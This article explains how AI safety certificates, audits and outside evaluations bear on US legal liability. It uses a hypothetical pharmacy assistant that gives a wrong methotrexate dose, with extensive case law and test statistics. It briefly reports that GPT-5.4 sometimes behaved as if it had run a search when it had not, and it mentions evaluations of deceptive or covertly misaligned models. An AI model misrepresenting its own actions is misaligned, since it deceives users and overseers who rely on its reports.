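# How AI safety certification affects the legal liability of developers and certifiers

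## What does an AI safety certificate say, and what does a court ask after an AI system causes harm?

In AI safety certification, an outside body, the certifier, checks an AI system or the company behind it against a stated standard and then declares that the system or company met it. The developer is the company that builds the system, and the deployer is a business that uses it for its customers or staff. Other industries have long worked this way. For example, testing laboratories approve electrical appliances, and accounting firms give opinions on companies' books. The practice is only beginning in AI. Recent US laws and bills call the certifier an independent verification organization, or IVO.

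Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm. In the United States, most injury law is state law, and judges made much of it while deciding cases about drivers, doctors and manufacturers. When a certified AI system injures someone, a court has to decide how the certificate affects the claim. The judge might let the jury treat it as one piece of evidence that the developer took reasonable care. A legislature might go further and tell courts to presume reasonable care until the injured person brings evidence against it, or bar the claim altogether. The injured person might also be able to sue the certifier for careless checking. These rules affect what a developer gains by buying a certificate and what a certifier risks by issuing one too easily.

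In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain uses an AI assistant in its app to answer customers' questions about their medicines. The developer paid a certifier to check version 4.0 of the assistant against a standard on harmful medical advice, and it passed. The developer then replaced it with version 4.1. Three weeks after the update, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks how to take methotrexate, which patients with this disease take once a week. The assistant gives the weekly dose as the daily dose. The patient follows the advice for several days and ends up in the hospital with damaged bone marrow. The patient might sue the developer, the pharmacy or the certifier.

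### Tests, audits and certificates

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for outside parties assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying AI models and systems. People use these words interchangeably, but a court would have to distinguish them, because a test, an audit and a certificate support different conclusions about what happened to the patient.

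A test of a model shows how one version behaves on a set of tasks under set conditions. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says that each outside laboratory it works with applies its own methods and arrives at a claim about a particular capability. For the GPT-5 model, the subjects included deception, laboratory biology and offensive hacking. A good result on one subject doesn't show how the model would perform on the others. Suppose a laboratory asked version 4.0 of the pharmacy assistant 2,000 questions about drug doses and found two dangerous answers. It could report that rate for those questions and that version, but it could not report that version 4.0 was safe, and it would have no direct evidence about version 4.1.

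An audit of a developer's procedures assesses conduct. The auditor compares what the company's staff do with what a law, or the company's own written policy, requires of them, such as who signs off on a release, who monitors the system in use, and what happens after a complaint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and gives as an example whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. An auditor could also examine the developer's rule on when an update needs new testing, which no test of version 4.0 would reveal. But an auditor can truthfully report full compliance with a weak rule. If the developer's policy let staff ship small updates untested, and staff followed it, the developer could pass the audit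 and still release version 4.1 without testing it.

An AI safety certificate is a certifier's judgment, based on tests, an audit or both, that a particular version of a system or a particular company met, at a particular time, a standard set in advance. It does not establish that the standard was demanding enough, and that is a large assumption for AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement on what the key risks are.

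A pass-or-fail verdict also discards detail that a court might want. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low. But it also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A certificate would omit this second finding. In a lawsuit over those models, the developer could cite the first finding and the plaintiff the second.

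Some assessors are wary of stronger words such as "audit". METR published an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, because of confusion over whether it was an auditor. It wrote that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

### Who assesses advanced AI at the end of 2026

METR has since moved closer to that role. The most intensive outside scrutiny of leading AI models now comes from embedded assessors, who are employed by an outside group but work in the developer's offices and see nonpublic material. They write reports rather than issue certificates, and their reports depend on terms they negotiated with the companies.

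Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

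That is an improvement on earlier terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it, although it redacted nothing. They worked only from the company's internal risk report.

A developer's right to redact can make a safety report harder to use in court. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, kept its top-level conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it did. Members of the public can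 accept the conclusions on METR's reputation, but a court generally cannot, because federal judges admit an expert's opinion only if it rests on sufficient facts. A party who wanted to rely on such a report would probably have to obtain the missing evidence through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit can compel the other to hand over documents.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in AI models, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

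- The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace.
- OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of non-public information.
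- Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes two of Apollo's conditions that a litigator would notice. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

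Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The assessors' accounts largely support him. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was calling the limits on its work too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training."

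All of this work concerns dangers such as a model that covertly works against its developer. These teams don't check whether an AI pharmacy assistant handles methotrexate correctly, so a patient's lawyer would find little to use in their reports.

Illinois has instead made outside audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also known as SB 315, in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York passed similar laws earlier, but only Illinois requires developers to hire an independent auditor. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement on January 1, 2028. The requirement applies to frontier developers, the builders of the most advanced models, that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

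The audit is limited to one section of the act. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the duty as an annual "independent audit of compliance" with that section, which covers the frameworks that developers must write and publish on how they handle catastrophic risk. The auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance or lack of it. In the terms used above, this is an audit of procedures, and it does not lead to a certificate. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Financial auditors have had decades to work out what those words mean, but AI auditors have much less guidance. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a voluntary framework, released by a federal standards institute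 in 2023, as the only generally recognized one for managing AI risk. The same advocacy group reports that California has created a registry of AI auditors and, in SB 813, a process for setting standards for IVOs, while Virginia is studying whether to license them.

The Illinois audits may matter to injured people, but only indirectly. The act has rules on access, record keeping and publication of audit results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so a damaging audit could become public and be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The act gives injured people no right to sue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that in all three states only the attorney general can enforce these laws, and that they address the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. In Illinois the penalty is up to $1 million for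 a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The pharmacy's patient would have to rely on ordinary injury law.

### How the patient's lawsuit would run

The patient's most familiar claim is negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The patient must prove that each of four things is more likely true than not.

A court first asks whether the defendant owed the patient a duty to be careful. The pharmacy plainly did, since the patient was its customer. The developer probably did too, because it could foresee that people would act on the assistant's answers. It is much harder to say whether the certifier owed a duty to a patient it never dealt with, and courts have disagreed about this in cases involving other products.

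Breach is the failure to take reasonable care, and a certificate is most naturally relevant to this part of the case. Jurors ask what a reasonable company would have done. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947): a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose that repeating the certifier's dosing questions on version 4.1 would have cost $30,000, that a serious injury costs $4 million, and that the repeat test would have prevented it. If an untested update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an injury, the expected loss was $4,000, and skipping the test was reasonable. If the chance was 1 in 50, the expected loss was $80,000, and skipping the test was negligent. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but the parties would argue over the same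 quantities. The developer would cite the certificate as a reason to have thought P was small, and the patient would answer that the certifier had examined a different version.

To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would probably not have happened if the developer had taken the precaution. With AI systems, this can be the weakest part of the case. If version 4.1 gave a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 dosing questions, repeating the 2,000-question test would have had about an 86 percent chance of producing at least one, so the patient could argue that testing would have exposed the fault. If the rate was one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 18 percent, and the developer could concede that it should have tested but argue that a test would probably have found nothing. The patient would then do better to rely on a different failure, for example that nobody built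 in a check of the assistant's answer against the prescription on file.

The law also requires the harm to be a foreseeable result of the breach, and defendants will try to blame someone else, such as a pharmacist who could have caught the mistake. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

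Damage is easy to establish here because the patient has hospital bills, lost wages and pain. It could be the hardest element to establish in a case about bad financial advice or distress alone, because negligence law gives much less protection to people who suffer no physical injury.

The patient bears the burden of proof on all four elements. The defendant bears it for an affirmative defense, which is a fact that defeats a claim even when the rest of the patient's case is sound. A legislature can do a lot to reward certification just by changing who must prove what.

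The patient could also bring a product liability claim, which covers harm from defective products and can succeed even if the maker was careful. The type of claim that best fits a wrong dose is design defect. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow, said in 1998 that a product has a defective design when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving that alternative out made the product not reasonably safe. The patient would therefore propose a safer design, such as an assistant that reads doses from the prescription record instead of composing them, or one that hands every dosing question to a pharmacist. Some states also let a jury consider whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California goes further in the claimant's favor under *Barker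 v. Lull Engineering* (1978), which requires the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the patient shows that the design caused the injury.

In a negligence trial, the jury considers what the developer's staff knew, what they checked and what they skipped. In a design-defect trial, it considers the product that caused the harm. If that product is version 4.1 and the certificate covers version 4.0, the certificate is evidence that the developer took some care, but taking care is not a defense to a design-defect claim. The certificate helps against that claim only to the extent that it shows the design was reasonably safe, and the developer must then explain why a finding about version 4.0 also holds for version 4.1. The two claims still overlap, because comparing a design with a reasonable alternative is much like the negligence test of weighing the burden of a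 precaution against the probability and severity of the harm it would prevent. Even so, a developer that followed every rule can win on negligence and lose on design defect.

Strict product liability applies to those who make or sell products, but the California Supreme Court exempted pharmacies from it for the drugs they dispense in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), reasoning that a pharmacist mainly provides a service. The chain would argue that its assistant also mainly provides a service.

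### Is an AI assistant a product?

The developer would raise the more basic objection that text-generating software is not a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 definition of a product centers on tangible property. It also includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar way, but it excludes services.

Older cases on dangerous information reached different results. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book. The same court had earlier allowed such claims over a faulty aeronautical chart, which it saw as a technical tool, more like a compass than a book. In *Winter*, the court also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be treated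 like the charts. An AI assistant that states a wrong dose resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart.

Later rulings on algorithms have been mixed. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a risk score New Jersey judges used to decide whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under that state's law. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling a large group of lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media, declined to classify the platforms as wholes. She instead asked whether each feature the families complained about, such as weak age checks and parental controls, worked like part of a tangible product.

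*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to characters on the company's Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. She also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component of the product. That ruling matters when a small developer builds on a large company's model, as the pharmacy's developer may well have done.

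The ruling is important but limited. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then allow a claim. Other courts do not have to follow her ruling. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. Without such a law, the answer may vary by state, and much will depend on how the claimant describes the defect. If the patient complains that the assistant stated the wrong number, the developer will reply that a number is information, like a line in a mushroom guide. The stronger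 complaint is that the developer designed and released an assistant that could answer dosing questions without consulting the prescription record. A careful lawyer would plead that design defect, and also negligence in case the judge decides that the assistant is not a product.

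## Does passing a certification prove that the developer took reasonable care?

Usually it does not. In most American courts, the developer of the pharmacy assistant could show the jury its certificate as evidence of reasonable care, and the jury could still find that a careful company would have done more. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, reviewed 107 reported cases in which industry standards played a part, involving products from ladders to pickup trucks. They found that meeting a standard almost never settled a case for the defendant, and that missing one rarely settled it for the injured person. They don't present the sample as comprehensive, and it leaves out disputes that never reached a reported decision, so it can't show how often injured people accept a smaller settlement or decide not to sue because of a certificate.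 But the rule they describe is old and well established.

### Why courts treat compliance as a minimum

The classic case on whether following common practice proves reasonable care is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day. Another tug's master heard one and took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three other tows followed. The two tugs had only their masters' private radios, which didn't work. This was normal, since only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must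 decide what care requires.

The American Law Institute's summaries of the law, called Restatements, apply similar reasoning to government rules. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a defendant that obeyed a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Under section 4(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a jury deciding whether a product is defective may consider that it met a safety regulation, but compliance does not rule out a defect. Under section 4(a), however, a product that violates an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the regulation addresses.

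These sections concern government rules. A private certificate can hardly deserve more weight than compliance with those rules, and the *Restatement (Second)* also treats industry custom as a factor that does not decide the result.

Courts have several reasons for this caution. Legislators and standards committees write for ordinary cases, and a manufacturer may learn of a danger they never considered. Standards also go out of date. Companies often help write the private standards for their own industry, so a court that treated those standards as conclusive would let the industry define reasonable care for itself. Hurwitz and Lu add that custom deserves weight largely because it reflects accumulated experience, and committees are writing AI standards before much experience exists.

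The first reason could help the pharmacy's patient. Pharmacists have known for decades that patients can die from taking their weekly methotrexate dose every day. Even if the certifier's standard did not mention the drug, a jury could find that a reasonable developer would have added a safeguard for it.

### When compliance has been enough

Courts occasionally treat compliance as conclusive. According to a comment on section 288C, a court may accept the legal minimum as sufficient when the case presents the ordinary situation that lawmakers had in mind and involves no special danger. According to the comments on section 4, a court might do the same for a product when the regulation is recent, deals with the specific design or warning in dispute, and was made by the agency through a thorough and expert process.

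In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave her baby children's aspirin, and the baby developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain. The package warned of the syndrome only in English. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had no duty to add a Spanish warning, because the law required only English and legislatures and agencies were better placed to decide which languages to require.

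A certificate can also help defeat a claim when the plaintiff has little evidence to counter it. In *Alevromagiros v. Hechinger Co.* (1993), a man fell from a ladder that met the published standards of two private bodies, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and Underwriters Laboratories. His expert considered the design unsafe but had not tested that opinion and could cite no publication to support it. A federal appeals court agreed that the case should not go to the jury. Hurwitz and Lu also find in their cases that courts tend to give compliance substantial weight when the plaintiff offers no concrete alternative design and no other evidence of unreasonable danger. The pharmacy's patient can offer an alternative design, an assistant that reads the dose from the prescription record.

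### How the certificate counts in a design-defect claim

Since taking care is no defense to a design-defect claim, courts have had to decide whether jurors in such cases should hear about compliance at all. The California Supreme Court considered this question at length in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018). William Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup on a wet mountain road and was left quadriplegic. He argued that the truck was defective because stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to help a skidding driver, was only an optional extra. His expert estimated that including it would cost $300 to $350 a truck. Toyota answered that no competitor offered it on pickups at all, and the jury found for Toyota.

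On appeal, the court held that Toyota could not use its competitors' practice to show that it had acted reasonably. But the same evidence could help jurors judge whether the truck's design acceptably balanced safety, cost and usefulness, since other manufacturers' choices might reflect their own research. The court expected technical standards to help in much the same way. Before admitting such evidence, a trial judge must decide whether it bears on that balance. The judge may exclude it if it would mislead more than it would help, and must explain its limited purpose to the jury if a party asks.

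Justice Dato agreed with the result but thought the majority was too generous. He compared this kind of evidence to a Good Housekeeping seal of approval that nobody explains to the jury. The criticism applies well to an AI certificate offered on its own. A developer would be wise to call a witness from the certifier who can explain what the tests covered, what score counted as a pass, and how that score relates to the design the patient is challenging.

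Pennsylvania keeps certificates out of most design-defect trials. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Michael Sullivan sued after falling through the platform of a mobile scaffold, arguing that users could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The trial judge excluded evidence that the scaffold met ANSI standards and federal workplace safety rules. When jurors asked to inspect a sample scaffold, defense lawyers had to cover its certification stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the verdict. In the lead opinion, which three of the six justices joined, Justice Mundy reasoned that compliance is evidence of the maker's conduct and an outside body's opinion, but not of any characteristic of the product. A manufacturer could presumably still describe the features that made its product compliant.

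The scaffold companies replied that jurors without this information must rely on paid experts or guess. During deliberations, the jury had asked whether the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, inspects every product on the market. The companies counted at least 45 states that admit compliance evidence. Maggie Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* (2025) also places Pennsylvania in a clear minority, though it finds that courts often fail to explain how compliance evidence is relevant. Montana is in the minority too. In *Malcolm v. Evenflo Co* (2009), a case about a child's car seat, its supreme court rejected section 4(b) and excluded compliance evidence on whether the seat was defective, but allowed it on punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct.

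In these states, a judge might let the pharmacy assistant's developer present version 4.0's answers to the certifier's dosing questions as facts about the product, but exclude the certifier's conclusion that the assistant passed.

### State laws that presume a compliant product is safe

Some legislatures have given compliance more force for products in general. Four of their statutes show the range:

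| State | What the manufacturer must show | What the court then presumes | How the plaintiff can overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The design met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk in question, or a federal agency approved the product before sale | The manufacturer is not liable for the design | Prove that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information |
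| Colorado | The product met an applicable federal or state code, standard or regulation, or conformed to the state of the art when sold | The product was not defective and the manufacturer was not negligent | Bring sufficient contrary evidence |
| Tennessee | The product met a federal or state statute or regulation on matters such as design, testing or warnings | The product was not unreasonably dangerous in the matters covered | Bring sufficient contrary evidence |
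| Kansas | The relevant part of the product met a government design or performance standard | The product was not defective in design or performance | Prove that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions |

These presumptions that a product was sound add little if ordinary contrary evidence can defeat them, because the plaintiff already has to prove a defect or negligence. The presumption adds more in Texas, where the plaintiff must prove one of two particular things to defeat it. It may also matter in Colorado, where the judge must tell the jury about it.

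Two cases show how the Texas rule works. In *Wright v. Ford Motor Co.* (2007), parents sued after a Ford sport-utility vehicle backed over and killed their young son, arguing that it should have had sensors to detect objects behind it. A federal appeals court agreed that the federal standard on rear visibility governed this risk and upheld a verdict for Ford. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), by contrast, the front seats of a Lexus had collapsed backward in a rear-end crash and injured the children behind them. Hurwitz and Lu report that the court let the plaintiffs rebut the presumption with evidence that at least one of the applicable federal standards was inadequate to protect the public.

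Tennessee's highest court considered similar facts in *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler Corp.* (2008). A minivan seat collapsed in a crash and killed a baby sitting behind it. The court upheld more than $13 million in punitive damages even though the seat met the federal standard. In 2011 the legislature barred punitive damages for most products that comply with government standards.

A private AI certificate would not by itself raise any of the presumptions in the table, because they depend mainly on government standards. Colorado's alternative, conformity to the state of the art, is the most promising for a developer, who could offer a demanding certificate as part of the proof of conformity. A private standard can also gain force when an agency adopts it. In a Michigan case that Hurwitz and Lu describe, the state's presumption depended partly on OSHA's adoption of standards written by Underwriters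 Laboratories. But no federal agency has set a mandatory safety standard for general-purpose AI assistants, so in most states the pharmacy's developer could offer its certificate only as ordinary evidence. The exceptions are the few laws written specifically for AI.

### What makes a certificate persuasive

When compliance is only evidence of reasonable care, its strength depends on the details of the certification. A lawyer in the pharmacy case would want to know four things about the certificate for version 4.0.

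- Did the standard address this hazard? Section 4(b) gives compliance weight only for the risks that the regulation aims to reduce. A standard on harmful medical advice is a good match for a wrong dose. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, would be a much weaker match. It could show that the developer had a process for finding risks, but the patient could reply that the process missed this one.
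- Was the standard demanding, and who wrote it? Hurwitz and Lu describe one court that trusted standards from the International Organization for Standardization partly because of how the organization develops them. In another case, the evidence raised doubts about whether an ANSI committee represented a broad range of interests. Jurors would probably be less impressed by a standard that a developer's own trade association wrote, or by one that every applicant passes.
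- Did the certifier test the version that failed? Here it did not.
- Did the developer tell the certifier what it knew? According to the comments on section 4, compliance deserves little or no weight if the manufacturer gave the agency false information or withheld what the agency needed. The same reasoning applies easily to a private certifier. If the developer's own staff had already seen the assistant confuse weekly and daily doses and left this out of the application, the certificate could do the developer more harm than good.

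A developer's advertising can also be used against it. Hurwitz and Lu discuss a Maryland case in which the court allowed expert testimony that a company had promoted its product as meeting a standard without testing whether it did. If the pharmacy app still described the assistant as certified after the switch to version 4.1, the patient could argue that the label was misleading, and perhaps that they trusted the answer because of it.

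### How an audit can hurt the developer

The report behind a certificate can run to hundreds of pages, and it may help the injured person's case more than the developer's. Suppose the certifier passed version 4.0 but noted that the assistant sometimes gave a weekly dose as a daily one, and recommended checking each answer against the prescription on file. A product manager declined because the change would have delayed the launch by six weeks.

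In a negligence claim, that report is strong evidence against the developer. It shows that the developer knew of the hazard and that a safeguard was available, and the manager's reply shows what the safeguard would have cost. In Hand's terms, the patient has evidence of the burden of the precaution and some evidence of the probability of harm. The report also supports the design-defect claim because it describes a reasonable alternative design. It could even support punitive damages if the jury found that the developer had consciously accepted the danger.

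Juries do not always take that view. In *Kim*, the jury heard that a Toyota engineer had recommended making stability control standard on the Tundra, but still found for Toyota, which had argued that customers were sensitive to price and that the system would not have prevented the crash. In *Flax*, by contrast, the jury heard testimony that a company safety team had concluded years earlier that the minivan seats were inadequate, and that the company then had the minutes destroyed.

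Written policies carry a similar risk, because a company that breaks its own safety rules gives the other side evidence of carelessness. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a truck without a working backup alarm struck and killed a police officer. The company's own safety policy called for an alarm, and Massachusetts's highest court relied partly on that policy in upholding a criminal conviction. If the pharmacy developer had told the certifier that it would retest after every update, and then shipped version 4.1 untested, that promise would probably be the patient's best evidence.

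The patient could usually get the report through discovery, which in federal court covers documents that are relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the needs of the case. State rules are broadly similar. The patient could also subpoena the certifier's working papers. A judge can order everyone involved to keep trade secrets confidential, so the patient's lawyer may be able to read passages that the public never sees.

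Privilege gives a developer limited protection against having to disclose a certification report. Communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice are privileged, but the underlying facts are not. A separate rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. A company that buys certification to win customers or satisfy a regulator will have trouble protecting its report under either rule, even if a law firm hires the auditor. After the bank Capital One suffered a data breach in 2019, its lawyers engaged the security company Mandiant to report on the causes. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, finding that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work, and the bank had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its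 accountant.

Some courts have recognized a privilege for an organization's frank criticism of itself, but it is unreliable. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to routine safety reviews. The court reasoned that companies have many reasons to review safety even without the privilege, and seldom expect such reviews to stay confidential.

Obtaining the report is easier than using all of it at trial. Because the report is a statement made outside court, a party that offers it to prove that its contents are true must satisfy an exception to the hearsay rule or call someone from the certifier to testify. The patient can avoid this by offering the report only to show that the developer had been warned. In the negligence claim, the developer can likewise offer the certificate to show what it had reason to believe. But if it does, the patient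 can ask the judge to admit other parts of the report that the jury should, in fairness, also see.

### Is it careless to skip an available certification?

If the developer had never sought a certificate, the patient could instead draw a useful argument from *The T.J. Hooper*. Most tug companies supplied no radios, but Hand found it enough that some operators had considered them necessary, and he called the rest "too slack." If several competitors had their medical assistants certified, the patient could present this as evidence of what a careful developer does.

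The analogy is imperfect because a working radio would have warned the tugs about the storm, while a certificate prevents harm only if the checking behind it leads someone to find or fix a problem. As with the skipped retest of version 4.1, the patient would still have to prove causation, and a developer that ran equally good tests itself could answer that the missing certificate made no difference. Cost also matters, since outside certification of every update could burden a small company far more than a large one.

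Skipping certification can be evidence of carelessness, but it should rarely be enough by itself. Hurwitz and Lu report the same about failing to meet voluntary standards in general. California's new law on independent verification organizations is consistent with this. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require developers to hire one, and it creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard. It makes an audit under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

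### What courts have said about AI so far

No American court appears to have published a decision on how much an AI safety certificate or outside safety audit proves about reasonable care. The closest ruling concerns a technical standard. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Miami over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, Tesla wanted to refer to SAE J3016, an engineering society's classification of driving automation. Tesla said that under this classification the driver had to supervise the system at all times. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request to exclude it as unfairly prejudicial, but in August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

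The ruling is only a modest guide to how a court would treat a certificate, because J3016 classifies systems by how much of the driving they do, not by whether they are safe, and no outside body had certified Autopilot against it. The judge did treat the standard as something the jury could hear about and weigh, much as courts have treated ladder and scaffold standards. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to reach juries this way first, mostly through expert witnesses who use them to explain what competent development looks like. If so, the pharmacy developer's choice of expert would matter nearly as much as the certificate.

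## How much can an AI safety test show about the system people actually use?

Since most courts treat a certificate as evidence of care, its value depends on how well the tests behind it predict what the system does in ordinary use, which researchers call predictive validity. A certifier could test the pharmacy assistant carefully and still learn little about the answer a patient gets months later. The patient may ask something the test left out, the developer may have changed the model, or the pharmacy may have connected it to new tools. Experts may also disagree about which answers count as dangerous. Even if none of this happens, the certifier will have asked far fewer questions than patients will.

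### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose the certifier asks version 4.0 of the assistant 3,000 dosing questions and finds no dangerous answers. The assistant could still give dangerous answers at a low rate. If it failed on average once in every 2,000 questions, it would have about a 22 percent chance of getting through the test without a failure, and if it failed once in every 1,000, about a 5 percent chance.

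If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, a certifier can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This bound comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

For a system with 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures a day. The true number might be much lower, but the test can't show that. To support a limit of 10 failures a day, the certifier would need 3 million clean runs. If a pharmacy chain's customers asked 20,000 dosing questions a day, the same clean test would still be consistent with up to 20 dangerous answers a day.

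This result holds only if the test questions resemble the ones users actually ask and the certifier notices every failure. If the certifier's scoring method misses half of the dangerous answers, 3,000 apparently clean runs support only the claim that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 1 in 500.

A certifier can find faults like the methotrexate error faster by concentrating on hard questions, such as those about medicines that patients take once a week. But the failure rate on those questions differs from the rate in ordinary use, and converting one into the other has proved difficult.

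### How well tests have predicted behavior after release

The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of forecasting how often new models would misbehave. The traditional way tested each model on prompts that had caused trouble before. The other took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted the bad replies. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real traffic to check the forecasts.

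The comparison covered misbehaviors that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. For the types of forbidden content that both methods covered, the traditional test predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, little better than chance, while the replayed conversations predicted it 92 percent of the time. The rates estimated from the replayed conversations were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

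Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay method predicted this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. Across all 20 types of misbehavior they tracked in GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They warn that a replay of 1 million conversations would probably not include a disaster that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10 percent.

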